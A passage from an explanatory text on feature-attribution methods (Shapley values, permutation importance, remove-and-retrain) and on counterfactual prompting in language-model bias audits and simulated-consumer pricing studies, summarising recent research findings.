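So x₂ gets 40% of the credit for the output of a formula that doesn't include it. For a general correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the credits are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so perfectly correlated features each get half. Retraining also gives 0.6 and 0.4 here. Replacing a removed feature with a fixed value of 0 gives credits of 1 and 0, but a fixed value of −1 gives x₁ a credit of 2, because the prediction then rises from −1 to 1.

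### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard the conditional answer as a mistake. They use the same formula, f = x₁, with two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. Conditional draws again give the unused feature half the credit. To explain what went wrong, they distinguish a feature of the real object from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. In the world, x₁ and x₂ may share a cause, but inside the computer the inputs are the only causes of the output. Setting one input doesn't alter the others, so the effect of setting the inputs in S is

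E[Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ)] = E[f(xₛ, X′)],

which is the marginal average. Nobody needs to know how the real features affect each other to compute it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularized Shapley values in machine learning, had proposed the conditional version and computed the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right all along, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" it.

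Their derivation shows what happens to the output when someone overwrites an input, but it cannot show whether that is what people want to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They call marginal values "true to the model" because these credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because these also credit features that carry the same information.

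For the first kind of application, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average applicant's values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because marginal values measure the effect of overwriting some entries while leaving the others alone, which is what the test does. It supports using marginal values to describe the lender's model, but not to advise applicants, whose savings may change along with their salaries. For such advice, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces both kinds of draw with a causal model of the features.

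The other application was a search for genes. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with a blood cancer, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking, which spreads credit across correlated genes, found more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments doesn't care which member of a group the lasso kept. Fitting a different model can also spread the credit. An elastic net, a relative of the lasso, tends to share weight among correlated features, and marginal values then reflect this.

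Conditional credit also depends on which features the investigator lists. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input to the model, to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features received less. They think this could help detect hidden bias, such as that of the car insurance rule that had no entry for race. For the same model in the two-feature example, x₁ gets all the credit if x₂ is not on the list and 0.6 if it is.

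### Permutation and inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal draws is that they create strange inputs. In the two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 2 in about 0.16% of real cases. When the two are drawn independently, they differ by that much in about 16% of cases.

This problem is best known from permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's errors grow. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) warns that if a model's inputs include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Training did nothing to make the model's predictions for such cases sensible. A 2021 journal version, written with Zhou, makes the same argument.

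The strange inputs would do no harm if the model returned x₁ for every input. To see what learned models do, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 cases in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by their feature values. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. There were no training cases with high x₁ and low x₂, and for those inputs some trees predicted the value they had learned for high x₁ while others predicted the value for low x₂. The average therefore depended on both features, so shuffling x₂ made x₂ look important.

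A larger simulation had ten features, five of which had a true weight of 1. With independent features, random forests and neural networks ranked all ten correctly. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, both kinds of model ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. A linear model kept the right order because it extends the same straight-line relation into regions without data.

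The permutation importance score doesn't describe the forest's behavior in use, because it averages over inputs in the empty corner, which nobody will ever give the model. The score is arguably still accurate, since the forest does depend on x₂, but only for those inputs.

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional draws or retraining instead. Their formulas for linear models show how much the choice matters in the two-feature example:

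| Change to x₁ | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle it | 2 |
| Draw it given x₂ | 0.72 |
| Drop it and retrain | 0.36 |

The alternatives give lower numbers because x₂ can partly substitute for x₁. They assign x₂ no importance, since removing x₂ alone leaves every prediction unchanged. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is positive only because it also counts what x₂ contributes when x₁ is absent.

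On real data, whether an analyst only shuffles a feature or also retrains the model can change which features they keep. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high in importance when they only shuffled it and low when they also retrained the model.

### Removing pixels and training again

Photographs have far too many pixels to retrain a model without each one in turn. But retraining can test a method that claims to identify the important pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (Their lead author is Sara Hooker; the permutation study is by Giles Hooker.) It works as follows:

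1. Train an image classifier and have the method under test score every pixel of every image by its importance.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color. Do this in both the training images and the test images.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. The further it falls, the better the method did at finding informative pixels.

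The experiment used three image collections: ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images of everyday objects; Birdsnap, with 47,386 of birds; and Food 101, with 75,750 of dishes. All the classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design at the time. Testing 18 scoring methods required 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each to average out differences between training runs.

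The need for retraining is clearest when the pixels to remove are chosen at random:

| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed, retrained | 63.53% |

The same removal lowered the existing network's accuracy by 76 percentage points and a retrained network's by only 13. So most of the loss without retraining came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information. On this benchmark, three popular methods that score pixels by how strongly the output responds to them did no better than random scores at finding pixels whose removal lowers a retrained network's accuracy. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of such scores did far better.

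One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one for which the method scored the pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set. Training without a feature, like training without certain documents, shows what a model can learn from the remaining data.

Hooker and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. Removing more and more pixels should then reveal any redundancy, since accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

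This reply is reasonable for a drop in accuracy but weaker for the lack of one. If x₁ and x₂ were almost perfectly correlated, removing x₁ and retraining would barely lower accuracy, even if the original model used only x₁. Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data has the same problem. The data have 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label, and a deliberately bad ranking removes the other 12 first. Accuracy falls quickly without retraining, but with retraining it holds until the informative features start to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking. But in their formula all 16 features share a common source of noise, so a fitted model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel the noise in the other 4, and removing them does damage that model. A retrained model recovers because it can cancel the noise using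 the 4 features that remain.

A later result casts doubt on ROAR scores even as a measure of what is in the data. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the maps of pixel scores before removing any pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurring the maps causes pixels to be removed in solid patches. On a data set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after half the pixels were removed at random and 28% after one random rectangle covering half the image was removed, though neither choice of pixels depends on the network. Song and colleagues therefore advise against treating a better score as proof that a map contains more information about the model.

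Retraining can also be done in several ways. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) compares training from scratch, continuing to train the existing network, and adjusting only its final classification layer. The last option keeps most of the original network, which partly answers the objection that retraining means studying a different model.

### How researchers choose in 2025 and 2026

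There is still no agreed default between conditional and marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and omits the marginal one. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal draws, and describes the choice as "not a settled matter".

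Users may make the choice without noticing. The documentation for SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' software package, states that someone must decide how to handle correlated features, but the package also offers an automatic setting. For tree-based models, the alternative to marginal draws is a "path-dependent" mode, which weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. shapiq's *TreeExplainer*, a similar tool, uses the path-dependent mode unless the user asks for the marginal one. Two analysts who accept the defaults of different packages can therefore get different credits for the same prediction.

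*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) compares removal methods on the same models and finds that one gives great weight to a house's grade while another emphasizes its floor area. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports marginal and conditional values side by side for four prediction tasks on US census data, so readers can see how much a conclusion about unequal treatment depends on which values are used.

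Like Chen and colleagues, Gnasso treats conditional and marginal importance as answers to different questions, and he adds a way to calculate error bars for conditional importance. One of his simulations is nearly the same as the example above. The model is 2x₁ + x₃, so it doesn't use x₂, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Importance here means a portion of the variance in the model's predictions. The conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28 and its marginal importance is 0. Its conditional importance was significant in all 60 simulated data sets, while its marginal importance was significant in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

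Gnasso's error bars become unreliable when features are nearly copies of each other. At a correlation of 0.9, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 73% of the time for one feature of the pair and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not help. He recommends reporting a single importance for the whole group of correlated features.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) still try to repair permutation. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, they note that shuffling a feature freely can produce impossible cases, such as a retired child. One of their alternatives is to transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. This keeps the new cases close to real ones, but it also changes the question, because the result measures only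 the information that a feature shares with no other.

The names of these measures can also be misleading. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal importance" to mean how much a feature used alone improves on a constant guess. By that definition, x₂ has an importance of 0.64 in the two-feature example, while marginal draws give it 0. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature credits because, they argue, such results are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them.

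Retraining used to take so much computation that methods needing only the existing model were favored, but this is changing. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains one additional network to reproduce the original model's outputs when some of the inputs are hidden. A perfect copy would give the conditional average for every set of features. Tabular foundation models take a whole table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict the label of a new row, so an analyst can "retrain" without a feature by deleting its column from the table. The network's parameters stay fixed, but the resulting predictor is new. If the labels are the old model's outputs, the new predictions estimate that model's conditional average, and if they are the real outcomes, the predictions show what a replacement could do without the feature.

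## A medical question with the patient's gender changed

To test whether a language model's diagnosis depends on the patient's gender, evaluators rewrite the question, because text has no gender column to overwrite or delete. They change "a 45-year-old man" to "a 45-year-old woman", change the pronouns to match, and run the model on both versions. In this method, called counterfactual prompting, evaluators edit one attribute, keep the rest of the text the same, and attribute any change in the output to that attribute. They often report the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes.

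Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how this attribution can go wrong in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding those in which gender matters clinically. They made two copies of each question, swapping all the gendered words in one and rewording a single sentence in the other, with the aim of keeping the substance the same. They compared two DeepSeek models' answers to the original with their answers to each copy.

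| Model size | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if gender swaps caused no more flips than paraphrases. For the smaller model, the gap could easily be due to chance. Rewording an arbitrary sentence changed almost as many of its diagnoses as swapping the gender did, but an evaluator who had tried only the gender swap might have reported that gender decides one diagnosis in seven. For the larger model, the gender swap caused more flips than the paraphrase, but the excess was 1.4 percentage points, not 7.4.

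### Two changes in one edit

Changing the gender stated in a text requires changing its words, and the new words can affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to gender. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the wording that expresses it. The same change of gender can also be written in several ways, and the model may respond differently to each, just as the result of an operation may depend on the surgeon.

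As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a baseline edit that should not matter. They mostly use paraphrases, which they liken to a placebo.

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a set of patient descriptions, the model Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a full paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of the swap, and comparing a full rewrite in a livelier style with a one-word paraphrase would overstate the effect of the style.

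To avoid this, they had another language model paraphrase each description, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the gender swap. In one description, a patient asks about arm pain after sneezing. The gender swap changes one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changes only "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a data set whose creators had reported that changes of gender and style affect language models' treatment decisions more than they affect human experts' decisions. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should see a clinician, and needs resources such as lab tests. They tried four edits on two Llama models: swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions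 of uncertainty, and adding colorful language. They measured the change in answers to each question in five ways, which made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, the edit had a larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5, all of them for colorful language on the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

Length may partly explain even those five results. Some of the colorful rewrites changed several times as many tokens as the original contained, and the paraphrases couldn't always match that number, though Yang and colleagues think the difference was usually too small to explain the effect. They also tried a cruder baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of each description. Compared with this baseline, uncertain and colorful language both seemed to have large effects, while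 gender still had none.

A simpler control would be to run the model several times on the unchanged question, but this measures only the variation that arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It does not measure how the model reacts to a trivial change of wording. If a model always gave the same answer to the same text but a new answer whenever any word changed, its answers would not vary across reruns, so every edit would appear to have an effect.

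Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt in the MedPerturb data and examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 combinations, but it exceeded the effect of a paraphrase in only 2 of those 14. They caution that the two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

### A test on each question

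Let pᵢ be the original text of question i, pᵢ′ the text with the gender changed, and pᵢ″ the paraphrase. Let d measure how far apart the model's answer probabilities are on two texts. The gender edit's excess effect on question i is

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

Yang and colleagues use a one-sided paired t-test, with the null hypothesis that Δ averages zero or less. The test statistic is t = mean(Δ) / (s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of the Δᵢ and n is the number of questions.

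One of their choices for d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For a yes-or-no question, where a and b are the probabilities of "yes" on the two texts, it equals

d = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, with H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

Here is an example with four invented questions:

| P(yes), original | P(yes), gender swapped | P(yes), paraphrased | d, gender | d, paraphrase | Δ |
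|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.021 | 0.007 | +0.014 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.003 | +0.007 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.016 | 0.010 | +0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Both edits flip the answer to the third question and no other, so both have a flip rate of 25%. But in three of the four questions, the probabilities moved further after the gender swap than after the other edit. The average Δ is 0.006 and t is 1.9, below the 2.35 needed for significance at the 5% level with four questions. A hundred questions with the same average and spread would give a t of about 9.5.

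In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that such distances detect effects that flip rates miss, especially when nearly all the answers are the same. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, classified 99 of the 100 MedPerturb patients as needing resources, so counting flips could reveal little. But calculating the distances requires the model's output probabilities, which some vendors do not provide.

To check that their test could find an effect, they asked the two Llama models "Is this patient male?" after swapping the patient's gender. The answer flipped for 87% of patients with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer.

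### Direction as well as size

The test above measures how far the answers move, regardless of direction. Suppose describing a patient as a woman always raises the log-odds of "yes" (the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by 0.5, while paraphrases raise or lower them by 1 at random. Paraphrases then move each answer twice as far, but over many questions their average effect is close to zero, while the average effect of gender is still 0.5.

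Yang and colleagues looked for such a consistent shift in Bias-in-Bios, a data set of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. They then fitted

(log-odds of "professor" after the swap) − (log-odds after the paraphrase) = β · direction + error,

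where the direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller one. Turning a man into a woman therefore lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, which multiplies the odds by 0.6.

If the probability of "professor" had been 50%, this would have lowered it to 38%. But the models' probabilities were rarely near 50%. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed an answer. For the larger model, the flip rate after a gender swap was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase. The bias is consistent, but small compared with the differences between biographies.

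The distinction between size and direction also matters for Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a request. Tamkin and colleagues created DiscrimEval in 2023 and reported discrimination by Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, so their results cannot contradict that finding. They compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that each differed in gender, race or age. With the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

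These tests compared only the sizes of the shifts. An average shift of a full unit over 70 decisions suggests a consistent direction. To attribute it to general sensitivity to wording, we would need to know whether paraphrases also shift the log-odds in one direction on average. They sometimes do, as Yang and colleagues found when they repeated an older study of pain treatment with the small model GPT-2 Large. Before correction for the number of tests, 13 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant average difference in the probability of refusing treatment, and so did all 28 of the matched paraphrases.

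### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning. To match one colorful rewrite of the question about sneezing, the paraphrasing model had to add a lot of text. Its version describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and ends with a question about whether to "consider this urgent". Neither detail is in the original, and a doctor might well respond differently to them. Yang and colleagues point out that such changes inflate the effect of the baseline, so an attribute needs a larger effect to stand out from it.

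The samples are also small. With 100 patient descriptions, an excess flip rate of 1.4 points, like the larger DeepSeek model's on MedQA, would amount to one or two answers. Even 919 questions leave considerable uncertainty. The smaller DeepSeek model's gap of 0.8 points, with a p-value of 0.27, implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could be as high as 3 points.

Changing the patient's gender can affect a model's answer even if the effect is no larger than that of a paraphrase. If a model changes a woman's diagnosis because the text says "she", it makes no difference to her that rewording another sentence might have changed it too. Comparing the two effects shows whether the model is especially sensitive to gender, but not whether it would have treated her the same way had she been a man.

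### Fixing the wording or varying it

Epidemiologists have two other ways to handle multiple versions of a treatment, and both work for text. One is to specify the edit so closely that the remaining differences do not matter. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, put all information about the patient's identity in a fixed place. Some of their prompts state it directly, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and others give only a name. The rest of the prompt stays the same, except that the pronouns sometimes change. They compared patients of four races and both sexes with a white man who had the same symptoms, using 24 configurations of 17 models. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All differences in the pain ratings were equivalent to zero within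 one point on a ten-point scale, but the results for opioid prescriptions were less precise.

They used repeated sampling as a control, which is too weak to establish an effect of race but is less of a problem for a null result. They found that changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as asking the same question again, so a stricter control is unlikely to reveal an effect.

Young and Matthews's pilot shows that keeping too much fixed can hide an effect. The prompts included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it into their answer every time. Changing the patient's race or sex could not have affected those answers, so they removed the rating before the main study.

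The other approach is to vary the wording and see whether the result holds. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated that the user was Black or white through an explicit label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two of these cues led to opposite conclusions about which group the model favored. If the direction shown by the majority of cues is taken as correct, an audit with a single cue would have gotten it wrong about a third of the time.

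The answers depended more on how a prompt signaled race than on which race it signaled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answer to each request, then correlated these changes between conditions. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of cue, and about 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of cue. Three lists of first names with little overlap had almost identical effects. But Black names and white names did too, so much of the similarity between the lists may come from adding any name at all.

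Dialect had the least in common with the other cues, probably because it changes the wording of the request. OLMo 2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed either other model's. An evaluator would be wrong to call this an effect of race, because the model was responding to grammar and vocabulary.

### Removing an attribute and replacing it

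Evaluators can also delete an attribute instead of changing its value, which tests something different. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make both kinds of edit. One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this was undetermined.

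When Matton and colleagues swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. When they removed all mention of wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, while Claude still declined to choose. The removal showed that mentioning wealth at all affected the GPT models' answers, perhaps because developers train models to avoid judging people by their social group. The swap shows only whether it matters which man is rich, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have missed most of the influence of wealth on GPT-4o.

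A model may still assume a value for an attribute that has been removed from the prompt. When Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to guess the race of users whose messages gave no cue, two guessed "white" nearly every time, though "unknown" was an option. For those two models, deleting "Black" from a prompt may have much the same effect as replacing it with "white", and deleting "white" may change little.

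Deletions can also be incomplete. When asked to remove a patient's gender, GPT-4o changed "a 34-year-old man" to "a 34-year-old" but left "he is thin and poorly kept". In another case, Matton and colleagues wanted to swap the races of a Black man and a white woman, which should have produced a white man and a Black woman. GPT-4o also swapped their sexes, so any change in the answer could have been due to either attribute.

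Deleting a patient's race from a note can fail in the same way if the patient's name suggests it. Suppose a note says that a patient called Lakisha Washington is Black, and a model changes its recommendation if either the name or the word "Black" suggests that she is. Deleting only the word or changing only the name has no effect, because the other cue remains. An evaluator who tried each edit separately would wrongly conclude that the model ignores race, and would have to make both edits together to see its effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when attributes are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

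### Names that signal class as well as race

Changing a name can also add information the evaluator did not intend. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) classifies first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment by the typical education of the mothers who chose them. Of the 18 white names it classifies, 11 are in the highest group and none in the lowest. Of the 14 Black names, none are in the highest group and 2 are in the lowest. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" may therefore change the applicant's apparent class as well as her race.

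Matching names by class would help but is difficult. Researchers have measured how people perceive the class of individual names, but the main source gives the results as a chart without the underlying numbers.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. An employer who sees only a name can react to everything it suggests, so changing names is a fair way to test how a hiring model treats applicants called Lakisha, but it can't show how the model would treat two applicants of the same apparent class but different races. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe any gap they find as a response to everything a name conveys, and they distinguish their method from counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) likewise treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for signals in a name, not as facts about applicants.

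Recent name audits have mostly found small gaps or none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 14 models, with more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. Among OpenAI's models, the gap favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and was no longer detectable in 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank at least as much as any demographic signal did.

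Such results may occur because models do not always connect a name with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 first names typical of Black Americans, it guessed that the user was Black in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. Morla and colleagues used full names and found that models identified the intended race almost perfectly. The findings may differ because surnames make the signal clearer and because the models in the first study could answer "unknown". A null result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator checks that the model inferred the intended attribute.

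A single name may also have an effect unrelated to its group. Young and Matthews used two white male names as the reference for one set of cases. The model Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the difference would have looked like a slight bias against white men.

The baseline must also use the same number of scores as the comparison. Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three races and two sexes, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This gap should not be compared with the difference between two runs on the same name, because six random scores have a larger range on average than two. If the scores are normally distributed, the average range is 2.25 times as large even when names have no effect. In an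 earlier draft, Morla and colleagues made this comparison, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

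## A simulated shopper who sees a different price

A name audit tests how a model treats people. Researchers also use language models to imitate people. They give a model a survey question or an economic decision and treat its answers as those of a human subject. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, recommend such simulations mainly for exploring ideas before an experiment with real people. Their simulations took minutes and cost very little.

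A store could use this method to estimate how many customers it would lose by raising a price. The obvious approach is to describe the product, give a price, run the model many times, and repeat with a different price. Only the price in the prompt changes, as in a randomized experiment, but the model may also assume a different shopper or store at each price. Human subjects have a shopping history before anyone shows them a price, whereas the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about the shopper and the store, using the price as one of its few clues.

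### What the model infers from a price

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this with 40 grocery and household products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola. They looked up each product's regular price at Walmart and tested 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They ran GPT-4o mini 50 times on each prompt.

First they gave the model the current price and asked it, in separate prompts, to fill in what the shopper had paid last time, the price of a similar product from another brand, and the number of days until the product expired. All three numbers tended to rise with the current price. Such associations are plausible across real stores, since an expensive store may charge more for every brand. But one store raising one price can't change what a customer paid last month or when the product on the shelf expires.

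Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the shopper would buy the product, and asked a similar question of 1,000 people in the United States. They excluded 9 of these people under rules set in advance. Each person saw all 40 products at randomly chosen prices. People bought less as the price rose. The simulated shopper's purchases rose with the price at first and then fell, so the demand curve was an inverted U. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, a price that is rare in real stores.

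The inferred details and the purchases came from separate prompts, so these results don't prove that the details caused the bend in the curve. The explanation is still plausible, because a shopper who takes a low price as a sign that the yogurt is about to expire has a reason not to buy it.

To illustrate how large the distortion can be, suppose demand is 100 − 10(p − c), where p is the product's price and c is the competitor's.

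| Scenario | p | c | Demand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 100 | |
| Raise p, hold c | 6 | 5 | 90 | −10 |
| Raise p, let the model infer c | 6 | 5.80 | 98 | −2 |

The last row resembles the third reading of the tutoring example, in which someone looks at typical cases instead of making a change. If the model always raises c by 0.80 when p rises by 1, its demand curve is 110 − 2p, while the true curve with c at 5 is 150 − 10p. Revenue is highest at a price of 7.50 on the true curve and 27.50 on the model's. A store that charged 27.50 would sell nothing, because true demand reaches zero at 15.

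Gui and Toubia give the general formula for the linear case. If β is the true effect of price and U stands for everything else that affects demand, a regression of purchases on price estimates

β + Cov(U, p) / Var(p).

Here β is −10 and the second term is +8. If the model raised c by more than p, the second term would exceed 10 and demand would seem to rise with the price.

### Stating the missing details

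One remedy is to put the missing details in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the price. Gui and Toubia had the model invent 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and then showed every persona every price. This brought the demand curve closer to the human one on average, but a gap remained.

For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing product, which they set at Coca-Cola's regular price of $8.26. The simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor, and otherwise didn't. Real demand doesn't change so abruptly, because many shoppers never check the other price and some care more about taste. Gui and Toubia attribute the abrupt change to focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Statisticians can adjust for a competitor's price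 after human subjects have made their choices, but adding it to a prompt changes what the simulated shopper chooses.

The effect is not always so extreme. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model chose between Pampers and Huggies diapers, with Huggies priced at 30 cents. The model almost always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies. Above 30 cents, demand for Pampers declined overall as their price rose, but it never reached zero.

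Stating a product's earlier price can also change how strongly simulated buyers respond to price. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) compares prompts that announce a discount from an original price with prompts that give only the final price. When the prompts gave only the final price, the buyers' price elasticity (the percentage change in purchases for a 1% change in price) was about 54% of its value with the discount announced. We can't tell from this comparison whether the original price corrected a bad inference, drew too much attention to the discount, or did both.

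More detail about the shopper doesn't always make the simulation more accurate. Gui and Toubia took a panel of people who had answered the same pricing questions and many others, and added these people's characteristics to the prompts in 12 stages. With 14 demographic details, the model's purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but adding risk aversion, numeracy, environmental attitudes and other traits raised it back to about 20. Gui and Toubia suggest the reason is focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in focus, but they added the details in only one order. The spending score bears most directly on the question, so the relevance of the details may matter more than their number.

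*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) uses the same panel's pricing data and finds a systematic bias in the purchases predicted by "digital twins", models each prompted with a detailed profile of one real person. It therefore uses the predictions to supplement human answers rather than replace them.

A single detail in the prompt can even determine whether a simulated shopper responds to price. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) showed three models pictures of store shelves. When the prompt only asked for a product from some category, the models chose by product, although they could read nearly all the prices. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, all three bought less of a product at each higher price. Two of them had price elasticities close to −2.62, the average of 1,851 published estimates for real brands. This agreement is hard to interpret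 because a researcher could get almost no price response or a realistic one by choosing how to describe the shopper.

### Checking for changes in the simulated person

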